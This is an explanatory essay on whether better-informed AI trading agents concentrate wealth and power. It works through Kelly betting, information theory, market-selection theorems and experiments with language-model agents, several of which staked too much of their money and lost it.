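# Information gathering and the concentration of wealth and power among AI agents

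## The question and the terms needed to answer it

The question is whether trade in a market of AI agents gradually moves wealth, and the influence that comes with it, towards whoever has the best information. These agents are computer programs that buy, sell and invest for people, and some of them can find out more than others before they act.

The theory predates AI agents. In 1956 John Kelly connected the quality of a gambler's information with the growth of the gambler's money, and economists have studied the cost of searching for prices since the early 1960s. Access to trading programs widened in 2026. In September the US brokerage Robinhood (2026) announced agents that trade around the clock for ordinary customers, and said that more than 150,000 people had already opened accounts for their own agents. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, puts the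 firm's customer base at roughly 29 million. Roberts also writes that agents are "transacting" there nearly 30 million times a day, but Robinhood's own figure counts uses of its tools, which provide market data as well as place trades.

Shopping agents are further behind. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) describes a trial in which the card network Visa sent 22 agents to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. Only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. Only 23% of adults trust AI to handle a transaction for them.

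### Two agents and a laptop

Suppose two people each send an agent to buy the same laptop, and sellers' prices are spread evenly between $400 and $600. One agent can check ten sellers and the other a thousand. George Stigler's *The Economics of Information* (1961) gives the formula: if prices are spread evenly between zero and one, the lowest of n prices is on average 1/(n + 1), which is 0.091 for ten sellers and 0.001 for a thousand. The first agent therefore pays about $418 on average and the second about $400.20, so checking a hundred times as many sellers saves about $18.

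Stigler argued more generally that search has diminishing returns however much prices vary. Wide search can even do harm if the agent has a poor understanding of what its owner wants. Many agents in Visa's trial bought the wrong thing because they did not ask the right question, such as whether a television had to work with a games console. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) reports a theoretical result by Liang about AI "clones" that look for a match, such as a partner, on a person's behalf. When a good match depends on many characteristics, small errors in the clone are enough to make its search through an infinite population worse than the person meeting two candidates face to face.

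On this evidence, the thousand-source agent looks like a modest threat. The question is still worth asking because agents can be rivals and can reinvest their gains. The $18 that one shopper saves costs the other shopper nothing, but if the two agents trade shares, the one with better information may profit at the other's expense and can put that profit into the next trade.

### Agents, principals and signals

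An autonomous economic agent is a program that buys, sells, bids or invests without a human approving each step. The definition includes older trading algorithms as well as agents that run on large language models, the text-generating systems behind ChatGPT and Claude. A Robinhood agent needs its customer to approve every trade by default, and becomes autonomous when the customer switches approvals off. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a payment system with user approval and a security check for every purchase, so agents that pay through it are not yet autonomous. Reuters' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026) reports that the company expects users eventually to delegate purchases within limits on spending, category or time, which would make those agents autonomous.

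An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for, which owns what the agent earns and bears its losses. PYMNTS's *Robinhood Lets AI Agents Trade Without Customer Sign-Off* (2026) notes that the customer bears the loss from a bad trade even when approvals are off, though Roberts finds it unclear who would be legally liable if something went wrong. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes removing the principal altogether, giving agents their own wallets, identities independent of any human operator, and the ability to own assets outright. Users still usually delegate to programs that search and transact for them, as in *Magentic Marketplace* (2025). Hadfield and Koh compare delegation to an incomplete contract because nobody can write down everything the agent should care about, so an agent may be very good at pursuing something slightly different from its principal's interest.

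A signal is an observation that tells an agent something about an uncertain outcome, such as a price quote, a weather forecast or a satellite image. An agent has an information advantage if its signal is more accurate, earlier or cheaper than those of other agents in the same market. These are separate things, and an agent can have one without the others:

- Accuracy means being right more often. A forecast that is right nine times in ten beats one that is right three times in four, even if both arrive together.
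- Earliness means having the same news sooner. Its value can vanish within moments, once other traders have moved the price.
- Cost means paying less for the same news. It decides how many signals an agent can afford to collect.

Robinhood sells all of this by subscription. Customers can add near-term weather forecasts to an agent for $5 a month, near real-time data on other investors' positions for $10, or real-time alerts about unusual options trades for $30. Anyone with an account can subscribe, so subscribers gain an advantage only over people who don't. A $10 subscription costs $120 a year, which is 12% of a $1,000 account and 0.012% of a $1 million account.

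Exploration is spending resources to learn about options instead of using the best option known so far. In the laptop example, at one cent per seller checked, the thousand-source agent spends $10 to reach its price of $400.20, for a total of $410.20. It would do better to stop after 140 sellers, when the next check would cost more than it saves on average, for a total of about $402.80. At a hundredth of a cent per check, all thousand sellers are worth checking. An agent with cheaper search can therefore justify more of it, which turns its cost advantage into an accuracy advantage. A trading agent might explore by staking a little money on an untested strategy, giving up some return now in the hope of finding a better strategy for later.

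### How much a signal is worth

The number of sources is a poor measure of information, since a thousand websites that copy one report carry no more information than the report does. Signals can also complement one another, so that the last one matters most. For example, if an outcome depends on whether two hidden switches are in the same position, and each is equally likely to be up or down, an observer learns nothing about the outcome until they have seen both. *Information Synergy Maximizes the Growth Rate of Heterogeneous Groups* (2023) studies such an environment, in which the average information roughly doubles with each signal that a group adds. Returns to search increase in that environment, whereas Stigler found that they diminish in the search for prices.

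Mutual information avoids the problem. It measures how much a signal reduces uncertainty about an outcome on average, however many sources went into it. Take a fair coin that lands out of sight, and a sensor that reports heads or tails. Before the report, uncertainty about the coin is log 2, or 0.693 in the units called nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). If the sensor is right with probability p, whichever way the coin fell, the mutual information is

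I = log 2 + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p)

where the logarithms are natural ones. The first term is the uncertainty before the report, and the other two subtract what remains after it.

| Sensor is right | Uncertainty left (nats) | Mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 0.693 | 0 |
| 75% of the time | 0.562 | 0.131 |
| 90% of the time | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| always | 0 | 0.693 |

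The amount of information is far from proportional to accuracy. Raising accuracy from 75% to 90% nearly triples the information, so it helps the agent much more than one would expect from a 15-point increase. A sensor that is always wrong would also carry 0.693 nats, because its user can reverse every report. The amount of information also depends on the number of possible outcomes. *The Bayesian Origins of Growth Rates in Stochastic Environments* (Kemp and Bettencourt, 2022) gives a version of the formula for any number of equally likely outcomes. With ten outcomes, a sensor that is right 75% of the time carries 1.19 nats, about nine times as much as it does for the coin.

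### Why small differences grow

Growth is multiplicative when an agent reinvests its gains, so that each round multiplies its wealth instead of adding a fixed sum. The growth rate is the average change per round in the natural logarithm of wealth. Averaging percentage returns instead would be misleading, because an agent that gains 50% and then loses 50% has an average return of zero but only 75% of its original wealth. Its growth rate is −0.144 per round.

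If two agents start with $100 each and their wealth grows steadily at rates of 0.05 and 0.04 per round, the ratio of their wealth after n rounds is e^(0.01n). This ratio is 2.7 after 100 rounds and 148 after 500, when the faster-growing agent has 99.3% of their combined wealth. If they instead earned a flat $5 and $4 per round, the richer agent would always have less than 1.25 times the other's wealth.

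Real growth is never this steady, and luck compounds too. Kemp and Bettencourt (2021), in *Statistical Dynamics of Wealth Inequality in Stochastic Models of Growth*, work out how the two effects combine in a large population. If growth rates have no connection with starting wealth, the variance of log wealth after time t is

starting variance + σ²t + s²t²

Here σ is the volatility of each agent's returns and s is the standard deviation of growth rates across agents. The term in t is the effect of luck and the term in t² is the effect of lasting differences in growth, so luck matters more at first and differences in growth matter more later. With the values from the paper's simulations, a volatility of 15% a year and growth rates that vary by 2.5 percentage points, the second term overtakes the first after 36 years.

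Without redistribution, both terms drive inequality towards its maximum. Even agents with identical growth rates end up extremely unequal, though more slowly. So if a few agents own nearly everything in a market, that does not prove they were better informed.

### Measuring concentration, and among whom

Concentration is the degree to which a few agents hold most of the wealth or decide most of the trades. The simplest measure is the top share, the fraction of the total held by the largest holder (or, in a big population, by the top 1%). If five agents hold 1, 1, 2, 2 and 4 units, the top share is 4 out of 10, or 40%.

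The Gini coefficient is the average gap between two holdings, over all 25 ways of picking a first and a second holder, divided by twice the average holding. The average gap is 1.12 and the average holding is 2, so the Gini is 1.12/4, or 0.28. The Gini is 0 when all holdings are equal and nearly 1 when one member of a large population owns everything.

The Herfindahl index, which competition authorities use for market shares, is the sum of the squared shares, here 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.26. It would be 0.20 if five holders had equal shares and 1 if one holder had everything.

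These measures can disagree widely. Adding five agents with no money raises the Gini coefficient from 0.28 to 0.64 but leaves the top share and the Herfindahl index unchanged. Adding people to a population is hard, but anyone can start another program, so a Gini coefficient across agents may depend more on how many programs are running than on who has the money.

Measured concentration also depends on whether holdings are counted by agent or by principal. If one person owns the four smaller agents and another owns the largest, the first person has the top share among principals, at 60%. Counting by agent understates concentration in this case, but it can also overstate it. If one enormous agent manages the savings of a million people, concentration is extreme among agents but very low among principals.

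The third level is the companies whose models the agents run on. Customers in Robinhood's demonstration could choose between two OpenAI models and one from Anthropic, so millions of separate owners could depend on two suppliers. The suppliers collect fees rather than the trading profits, but a change to one model can alter the behaviour of every agent that uses it. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Inequality*, point out that only a few large firms can afford to train such models, so concentration at this level could be high from the start, regardless of how concentrated wealth and power are among agents or their owners.

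### The links in the argument

The claim that unequal information leads to concentrated power is really several claims, and it fails if any one of them does.

1. Better information has to produce faster growth in wealth. The agent must bet well on its signal, and the gain must exceed the signal's cost.
2. The difference in growth has to last long enough to outweigh luck, and the agents must go on reinvesting in markets where they compete with one another.
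3. The advantage has to renew itself. Wealth must buy new information at least as fast as prices, rivals and copying wear the old advantage away. Robinhood's pitch, hedge-fund tools for everyone, is a bet on the copying.
4. The gains have to collect in few hands at a level that matters, among principals or model companies. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, find that stronger models get better deals when agents bargain with each other, and warn that this could reinforce disparities between users. It would do so only if richer users tend to have the stronger models.
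5. Wealth has to turn into influence: over prices, over rules, or over what other people's agents are able to do. Sharp and colleagues, who sort inequalities by the availability, quality and quantity of agents, think the outcome could go either way, with power gathering among actors who already have resources or with access to opportunity widening.

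## How better information becomes faster growth in wealth

Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler with a private wire that carries the results of baseball games before anyone else hears them. The teams are evenly matched and the odds are even, so a winning $1 bet returns $2. If the wire is never wrong, the gambler should bet everything on every game. Wealth then doubles with each game, which is a growth rate of log 2, or 0.693. A perfect report of each game also carries 0.693 nats of information, and Kelly showed that the two numbers are still equal when the wire makes mistakes.

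### Betting on a wire that is sometimes wrong

Suppose the wire is right 90% of the time. Betting everything still gives the highest average wealth, 357 times the starting sum after ten games. But that average comes entirely from the 35% of gamblers whose wire was right all ten times. They have 1,024 times their starting money, and the other 65% have nothing. After 50 games, 99.5% are broke.

Kelly's gambler instead stakes a fixed fraction f of current wealth on the team that the wire names. A win multiplies wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. If the wire is right with probability p, the growth rate per game is

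p log(1 + f) + (1 − p) log(1 − f)

A bigger stake raises the first term and lowers the second. Their sum is highest when f = 2p − 1, so the best stake is 80% of wealth with the 90% wire and 50% with a wire that is right 75% of the time. At that stake, 1 + f equals 2p and 1 − f equals 2(1 − p), so the growth rate becomes the earlier formula for the mutual information between a sensor and a coin. Wealth therefore grows at 0.368 per game with the 90% wire and 0.131 with the 75% wire. Over ten typical games, $100 becomes about $3,970 with the better wire and $370 with the worse one.

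Another description of the same bet works for any number of outcomes. The gambler splits all the money in proportion to the probabilities, with 90% on the team named over the wire and 10% on the other. At even odds, the 10% cancels an equal part of the 90%, leaving the net stake of 80%. In general, odds are fair if an outcome with probability P pays 1/P dollars for each dollar bet on it. A gambler who put a share b of wealth on the outcome that occurs therefore multiplies that wealth by b/P. If b is the outcome's probability given the signal, the average logarithm of b/P is by definition the mutual information.

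Kelly proved that this gambler eventually gets and stays ahead of anyone who keeps to a different fixed fraction. The proof requires that the gambler can reinvest winnings and choose how much to bet. Kelly's counterexample is a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. He should put the whole dollar on whichever bet has the highest expected return, because his gains add up but don't compound. An agent that saves its owner $18 on a laptop is in much the same position, because it doesn't get to reinvest the savings.

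### What wrong beliefs cost

So far the gambler has known exactly how reliable the wire is. Kemp and Bettencourt give the growth rate for an agent that may be mistaken about this:

growth rate = mutual information − average Kullback–Leibler divergence

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the agent's probabilities are from the true ones. It is zero if they agree and positive otherwise. For a sensor that is right with probability p, used by an agent that assumes it is right with probability x, the divergence is

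p log(p/x) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − x))

The table applies this to the two sensors, at even odds.

| Sensor is right | Agent assumes | Penalty (nats) | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75% | 0 | 0.131 |
| 75% | 90% | 0.092 | 0.038 |
| 75% | 95% | 0.225 | −0.094 |
| 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.368 |
| 90% | 75% | 0.072 | 0.296 |

An agent with a 75% sensor loses money in the long run if it assumes an accuracy above about 92%, even though its signal is useful. Overconfidence also increases the role of luck. By Kemp and Bettencourt's formula for volatility, an agent that treats a 75% sensor as a 90% one doubles the volatility of its returns and loses most of its growth. Underconfidence does less harm here, since an agent that treats a 90% sensor as a 75% one still grows more than twice as fast as an agent that judges a 75% sensor correctly.

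Experience can remove the penalty for misjudging a sensor's accuracy. In Kemp and Bettencourt's learning model, the difference between assumed and actual accuracy shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of observations. Differences in growth caused by this error should therefore fade, but learning cannot raise the growth rate above the information in the signal.

### Odds that already contain information

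Real odds are rarely as ignorant as Kelly's baseball bookmakers. If the odds imply probabilities of their own, and no one takes a cut, the growth rate is

divergence of the odds from the truth − divergence of the agent from the truth

Qian (2026) concludes in *A Mathematical Theory of Value* that an agent whose beliefs match the odds has zero growth in wealth, however accurate those beliefs are. An agent's knowledge increases its wealth only if the odds don't already reflect it. For example, if the odds already reflect a sensor that is right 75% of the time, owning the same sensor adds nothing to the agent's growth.

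A bookmaker's cut slows the growth of wealth, and it takes a larger share of that growth from agents with weaker information. Suppose a winning $1 bet on the coin pays $1.90 instead of $2. An agent whose sensor is right 90% of the time loses about 11% of its growth rate. An agent whose sensor is right 55% of the time, which had little growth to begin with, loses about 77%. A sensor that is right less than 52.6% of the time is no longer worth betting on.

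### Several agents in one pool

Kelly's gambler bets at odds set by others, but agents that trade with one another set the odds collectively. The simplest case is a parimutuel market, a betting pool in which those who bet on the winning outcome split all the stakes in proportion to their bets.

Suppose every agent bets all its wealth, split across the outcomes in proportion to the probabilities it assigns them. Let m be the share of the total pool bet on the outcome that occurs, so each dollar bet on that outcome pays 1/m dollars. If agent A bet a share a of its wealth on that outcome and agent B bet a share b, then A's wealth is multiplied by a/m and B's by b/m. The ratio of A's wealth to B's is therefore multiplied by a/b, since m cancels because both agents faced the same odds.

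Taking logarithms and averaging over many rounds gives

growth rate of A − growth rate of B = information of A − information of B

provided that both agents judge their signals correctly. Otherwise each agent's penalty for wrong beliefs comes off its information. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, derive the same cancellation for a market in which agents buy and sell contracts on an event. They also show that the market price is the average of the agents' beliefs weighted by wealth, so an agent that gains money also gains weight in the price.

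Say that A has a 90% sensor, B has a 75% sensor, both start with $100, and their errors are independent. Four things can happen in the first round:

| Whose sensor is right | Chance | A ends with | B ends with | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 67.5% | $109 | $91 | 1.20 |
| Only A's | 22.5% | $157 | $43 | 3.60 |
| Only B's | 7.5% | $24 | $176 | 0.13 |
| Neither | 2.5% | $57 | $143 | 0.40 |

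The average logarithm of the ratio is 0.237, which is 0.368 minus 0.131. Rounds in which the sensors disagree make up 30% of the total but account for more than half of this gap.

After ten typical rounds, A has about 11 times as much as B, or 91% of the money. After 20, it has about 115 times as much, or 99%. Luck can still put B ahead, which happens 19% of the time after ten rounds and 9% of the time after 20.

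B's information is good enough that its wealth would grow at 0.131 per round against outside bookmakers offering even odds. In the pool, B's wealth shrinks towards zero because no money comes in from outside and A knows more. A's growth also slows as it comes to own most of the pool, because the odds approach A's beliefs and there is less of B's money left to win. The equation gives the difference between the two growth rates, but not the rates themselves.

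The shared pool is essential. Early versions of Qian's paper wrongly claimed that the growth rates of several agents cannot add up to more than the information they hold jointly. An outside reviewer found a counterexample in which two agents with identical perfect sensors each bet their own money against fixed outside odds. Both grow at the maximum rate, so their growth rates add up to twice the supposed limit. Qian now restricts the claim to agents that share one bankroll or bet against one another.

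### Testing the equation on language models

Qian reports that a test on AI agents, with criteria made public beforehand, has since confirmed the prediction about growth gaps. The agents were instances of Claude Opus 4.8, a language model from Anthropic. Their world had eight equally likely states, equivalent to three coin flips, and each agent received a signal about it in words.

In the first part, the agents did not trade. Each agent stated how likely it thought each state was, given its signal, and these probabilities were used to calculate what it would earn by betting in the same proportions in a parimutuel pool. Three agents were tested with four ways of distributing the signals among them. In a separate case, two agents held signals that were valuable only when combined, like the two hidden switches described earlier. The table compares the information available with what the model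 extracted when one instance saw all the signals at once.

| Signals | Each agent's information (nats) | All signals together | What the model extracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate: one flip each | 0.693 | 2.079 | 2.079 |
| Overlapping: two flips' worth each | 1.386 | 2.079 | 1.769 |
| Clones: two agents share one signal | 0.693 | 1.386 | 1.386 |
| Noisy: each like a 90% sensor | 0.368 | 1.104 | 0.638 |
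| Paired: worthless alone | 0 | 0.693 | 0.621 |

The main criterion required the gap in growth between any two agents to match their gap in information to within 0.05 nats. The largest deviation was 0.046 nats, so the prediction passed.

This result is weaker than it sounds because every agent had the same amount of information in all four three-agent cases, so the equation mostly predicted equal growth. The one visible difference arose because an agent with overlapping signals was slightly too cautious about one of them. Its stated probabilities implied 1.301 nats instead of 1.386, a gap of 0.085. The largest deviation occurred in the same case and was more than half as large as the gap the equation had to explain.

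The measure of information came from the agents' own stated probabilities, so it captured what they claimed to know. An agent that treats a sensor that is right 75% of the time as if it were right 90% of the time claims 0.368 nats of information but has only 0.131, and its wealth grows at a rate of 0.038 against fair odds. Claimed information predicts growth only for agents that judge the reliability of their signals well, which Claude Opus 4.8 nearly always did in these simple puzzles.

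The result for the paired signals is more convincing. Each agent alone gave equal odds to every possibility and would have earned nothing. An instance that saw both signals extracted 0.621 nats, which is 90% of the maximum and well above the 0.347 needed to meet the criterion. Multiplying the two agents' separate forecasts still yields nothing, so the model must have worked out from the descriptions how the signals combined.

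More signals did not always help. With overlapping signals, the model reached the maximum of 2.079 nats using two but only 1.769 using all three, although the third added no new uncertainty. From three noisy signals, it extracted only 58% of the available information. An agent with a thousand sources could have the same problem on a larger scale.

Another criterion was that no group should grow faster than 2.079, the total uncertainty about the world. No group did, but this check could not have failed. At fair odds on eight states, even a bettor who puts everything on the right state only multiplies its money by eight, and the logarithm of eight is 2.079.

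### A live market, and two clones that parted

In the second part, the three agents did bet against each other, for 40 rounds in each of five runs. One agent had a perfect sensor and the other two had noisy ones. The agent with the perfect sensor ended every run with at least 99.9% of the money. In four of the five runs, ranking the agents by final wealth gave the same order as ranking them by the quality of their information.

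Theory alone predicts a more unequal result. The owner of a perfect sensor gains 0.325 nats per round over the owner of a 90% accurate one, which compounds over 40 rounds to a wealth ratio of about 440,000 to 1. The owner of the perfect sensor should hold 99.9% of their combined wealth after about 22 rounds. So the outcome is consistent with Kelly's mathematics but is not a precise test of it.

The agents may also have reached this result in a different way. In the run that broke the expected order, the two noisy agents tied at zero. An agent that follows Kelly's rule with a noisy sensor always keeps something on every outcome it thinks possible, so its wealth may become tiny but never reaches zero. The tie suggests that both agents had staked everything on a wrong outcome. With a 90% sensor, an agent that bets everything each time has a 1.5% chance of surviving 40 rounds. If so, bad betting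 ruined the noisy agents long before the gradual effect of worse information could have.

A check on agents with identical signals failed, which points to the same problem. Two clones have no information advantage over each other, so they should end up equally rich. The check allowed a gap of up to 10% and required at least four of the five runs to meet this limit, but only two did. In two others, the clones ended up with splits of 75 to 25 and 37.5 to 62.5. The fifth run produced no result because in one round nobody had bet on the state that occurred.

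According to the explanation published with the results, the agents bet all their money at once. A language model gives slightly different answers to the same question, so one clone occasionally bets differently from the other. If it loses everything, it can never bet again. However, the poorer clone still had money at the end of both unequal runs, which suggests that its losses were only partial. Even after a partial loss, the ratio between the clones' fortunes never recovers if they bet alike from then on, because identical bets multiply both fortunes by the same amount.

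This failure matters to the larger question at least as much as the successes do, because a 75 to 25 split between two agents looks like the result of an information advantage even though neither agent had one here.

Smaller bets would limit the damage from an agent's own errors and also slow the concentration of wealth. Professional gamblers often use fractional Kelly betting, staking a fixed fraction, such as a fifth, of the amount given by Kelly's formula. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that this is equivalent to full Kelly betting with the agent's belief replaced by a weighted average of its belief and the market's. They simulated 100 agents that staked a fifth of the Kelly amount on a repeated coin flip. After 150 rounds, wealth was spread much more evenly than it would have been under full Kelly betting.

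It is too early to generalise from any of these results. The market had three agents, all running on the same model, and charged no fees. No new agents could enter with fresh money or a better signal. Most importantly, the agents received their information for free and never had to look for it or decide when to stop searching.

### Agents that choose their own stakes

Other experiments suggest that poor staking is common in language models. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025) compares six models that either made fixed $10 bets or chose their own bets between $5 and $100. The models went bankrupt in 0% to 3.1% of games with fixed bets, and in 5% to 72% when they chose their own. The difference is partly due to the much larger bets allowed in the second case, and the highest rate came from Llama 3.1 8B, which is small and old by current standards. After a single loss,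 models that chose their own bets raised the share of their money at risk by 58%. With fixed bets the share rose by 10%, only because the balance had fallen.

Unlike the experiment with Claude, football betting involves a bookmaker's margin and requires the agent to work out its information for itself. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) gave five models detailed match and player statistics and had them bet through the 2023–24 English Premier League season at real odds, with a margin of about 5.3%. The models had to place at least one bet on every matchday, although a penny was enough. Over five runs each, all five lost money on average, from 7.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to 89.6% for Kimi K2.5. Only three of the 25 runs made a profit. Stronger models have since replaced all five.

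The main reason the models lost money was that their forecasts were worse than the bookmakers' odds, even though they had plenty of data. On the bets they placed, their average logarithmic error was 0.016 to 0.080 higher than the market's. By Kelly's formula, an agent that divides its wealth among the outcomes in proportion to the probabilities it assigns them would lose wealth at a rate equal to that difference, even before the bookmaker's margin.

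Poor bet sizing made matters worse. Nearly every model discussed Kelly's formula in its reasoning, but in nine of the 25 runs the agent placed its bets without a principled way of sizing them. In seven it wrote code for the formula and never used it. Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct version, failed to call it, and accidentally put 98% of its remaining money on Burnley against Luton. One GPT-5.4 run did better. It concluded from its results that it could not beat the odds and cut its bets to pennies for the rest of the season. By Kelly's formula, an agent without an advantage should bet nothing, and pennies were about as close to that as the rules allowed.

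## When the best informed end up with everything, and when they do not

In the betting pool, the agent with the better sensor took nearly all the money because in every round both agents staked everything they had on the same event. Investors, unlike these agents, also spend part of their wealth, choose from a limited set of assets and watch the prices others will pay. The market selection hypothesis in economics is the idea that the best informed still win under these conditions.

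Paul Cootner gave the usual argument for why the best informed end up with everything in 1964. Investors who forecast consistently better than average will accumulate wealth, and as they grow richer their trades will move prices closer to assets' true values. Blume and Easley's *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (2008) surveys economists' later attempts to prove this. The claim holds under fairly strict assumptions.

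### What the theorems require

Lawrence Blume and David Easley published the first result in 1992. If all agents save the same fraction of their wealth, those who invest to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth, as Kelly's gambler does, eventually own everything. If nobody invests that way, the agent with the most accurate beliefs does not necessarily win, because it can still invest badly.

Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, let agents choose how much to save. Each agent has a discount factor, a number below one that gives the weight of next period's satisfaction relative to this period's. Among agents with the same discount factor, those who predict accurately drive out the rest. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended this to every Pareto optimal allocation, meaning one where nobody could gain without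 someone else losing. They found that survival in the long run depends only on discount factors and beliefs, not on attitudes to risk.

This happens because agents give up spending in futures they think unlikely in exchange for spending in futures they think likely. Over time, a misinformed agent's probability for the events that happened becomes tiny compared with an accurate agent's, so it has sold nearly all its claims on the future that occurred. A cautious agent sells its claims more slowly but also ends up with almost none.

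In the simplest case, where each period's outcome is independent of the last, an agent's prospects come down to a survival index:

survival index = log(discount factor) − divergence of beliefs from the truth

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler measure from the previous section. An agent whose index is below another's eventually has a share of consumption that shrinks to nothing. The proof relies on four assumptions:

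- Markets are complete, which means that for every possible outcome agents can trade a contract that pays only if that outcome occurs.
- The total available to consume stays within fixed limits.
- The same finite group of agents trades for ever.
- Each agent maximises its expected discounted satisfaction, and would give up almost anything to avoid consuming nothing.

The survival results depend on the last assumption. Borovicka shows that a more flexible description of preferences, which separates dislike of risk from willingness to postpone spending, overturns them.

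### When the better saver wins

Suppose two agents trade contracts on a fair coin. One is patient but slightly wrong, and the other is less patient but exactly right.

| Agent | Discount factor | Believed chance of heads | Log of discount factor | Divergence | Survival index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saver | 0.99 | 55% | −0.010 | 0.005 | −0.015 |
| Forecaster | 0.98 | 50% | −0.020 | 0 | −0.020 |

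The saver has the higher index. If satisfaction is the logarithm of consumption, the saver spends 1% of its wealth each round and the forecaster spends 2%, and the forecaster loses more through this extra spending than it gains from perfect beliefs. Starting from equal wealth, the saver has about 13 times as much after 500 typical rounds and about 170 times as much after 1,000, though the forecaster is still ahead by luck 5% of the time after 1,000 rounds. The price of a contract on heads then settles near 55% of the combined price of heads and tails, so the market price is permanently wrong. The saver would win even if it believed the probability of heads was as high as about 57%.

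For an AI agent, the equivalent of the discount factor is the share of the account that its principal leaves invested. Saving can make up for a small disadvantage in information but hardly for a large one. In the earlier pool, the account with the 90% sensor gained 0.237 nats per round on the account with the 75% sensor. Its owner could withdraw 21% of it every round and still keep up with the other account, even if the other owner withdrew nothing. Agents also earn from information with each bet, whereas owners withdraw money by the month or year, so the more often agents bet, the less saving can make up for worse information.

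### When nobody is right

If agents with logarithmic satisfaction share a discount factor, their wealth shares change by exactly the rule a statistician would use to update the probabilities of competing theories. Each agent's belief corresponds to a theory, and its share of wealth corresponds to that theory's probability. Blume and Easley therefore conclude in their survey that selection cannot make prices more accurate than the best agent's beliefs, and can make them worse.

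Suppose one agent believes an event has a 60% chance, another believes 70%, and the truth is 65%. With equal wealth, the price starts out exactly right. But 60% is closer to the truth by 0.0005 nats in Kullback–Leibler terms, so the first agent eventually takes all the money and the price moves to 60%. It takes about 184,000 rounds just for the first agent's steady gain to match the typical swing from luck.

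If the truth is about 65.1% instead, the two agents have equal indices. Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, show that neither agent then wins for good. Wealth keeps shifting between them, and each repeatedly comes to hold almost all of it. With more than three possible outcomes and several agents whose indices tie, an agent whose beliefs lie between those of the others can vanish.

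These agents ignore the information in prices. In *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies*, agents learn naively from prices, and prices become more accurate than the most accurate agent.

For agents that learn from outcomes, considering more possible models can be a disadvantage. Suppose two agents each start with a range of models that includes the true one, but one agent has an extra unknown number to estimate. Both discover the truth, but the agent with more to estimate learns more slowly and disappears from the market. By the formula in the 2008 survey, one extra unknown reduces its relative wealth by about a factor of ten between the 100th and the 10,000th observation. Considering more models helps when the simpler range excludes the true one, because an agent limited to that range can never learn it.

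### Betting against the misinformed

An accurate agent can take a misinformed agent's money only if the two can bet against each other. Blume and Easley give an example with a single asset, which doubles any money invested in it. One buyer knows this, and the other believes the asset triples money. They have the same discount factor and the same preferences, which lead them to save more when they expect a higher return. The realist saves 25% of its wealth each period, and the optimist saves 37.5%.

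Both hold the same asset and so earn the same return, but the optimist's wealth grows 1.5 times as fast. They have equal wealth at the first date, and by the tenth the realist has 2.5% of the buyers' combined wealth. The survey describes a more elaborate version in which a contract on each outcome would let the realist bet against the optimist's forecast. Trading these contracts would drive the optimist out.

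Blume and Easley admit that the example is contrived, but the missing contracts are realistic. A purchasing agent may know that a supplier is likely to fail next month but have no way to bet on it. Beker and Chattopadhyay found that a patient agent with correct beliefs can lose everything in a market with only money and one risky asset. Still, restrictions on trade may sometimes serve people with conflicting beliefs better than complete markets do, and *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) proposes a way to judge when.

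Misinformed agents might also survive as a group if there are enough of them. DeLong, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann argued in 1991 that overconfident traders could thrive as a group because a few would be lucky enough to become very rich. Kelly's gambling problem shows a limit to this. If a million gamblers with wires that are right 90% of the time bet everything on every game, those who have not yet lost make the group richer for a while than a million followers of Kelly's rule. But after about 131 games the expected number of survivors falls below one, and starting with a thousand times as many gamblers would delay this by only about 66 games.

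Blume and Easley reject the 1991 argument on similar grounds. It lets the number of traders go to infinity before time does, but any real market has a finite number of traders. In such a market, if every overconfident trader's share of wealth eventually goes to zero, the group's share does too.

### When prices give the information away

The survival index applies to agents with different beliefs. Agents that differ only in what they can find out are harder to analyze, because an uninformed agent can infer from the price what the informed ones know. The 2008 survey found little theory on this, apart from an elaborate example by Mailath and Sandroni.

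Mailath and Sandroni (2000), in *Market Selection and Asymmetric Information*, model three rational agents who trade shares. Each period, some of them see a signal about the next dividend. A fourth trader acts on random beliefs and always holds a fixed share of total wealth, which keeps prices from fully revealing the signal. The outcome depends on how much noise this trader adds.

With little noise, or very informative signals, prices eventually reveal the signal to everyone and all three agents survive. With a lot of noise, prices hide the signal, and an agent that sees it much less often than another vanishes. When signals are weak, even a small difference in how often two agents see them can drive one out.

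With moderate noise, an agent that is informed almost all the time can vanish while one that is rarely informed survives. Suppose agent 2 sees the signal only when agent 1 sees it too, and agent 1 sometimes sees it alone. If nobody else ever sees the signal, agent 1 becomes so rich that its trades reveal it, and agent 2 survives by learning it from prices. Now suppose there is also an agent 3, who very occasionally sees the signal when the others do not. This exclusive knowledge lets agent 3 survive and keeps agent 1 from staying rich enough to reveal the signal fully, so agent 2 vanishes.

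This suggests that an agent that checks a thousand sources may gain more from a few that nobody else has than from hundreds that a richer rival also reads. Mailath and Sandroni present their results as examples rather than a general theory because all their agents have logarithmic preferences.

### Agents that learn from experience

The gaps considered so far persist, but some differences between agents are only differences in experience. Kemp and Bettencourt (2023), in *Learning increases growth and reduces inequality in shared noisy environments*, the version of their learning model published in the journal *PNAS Nexus*, separate the two. Growth equals information minus the penalty for wrong beliefs, so across a population

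variance of growth rates = variance of information + variance of penalties − 2 × covariance of information and penalties

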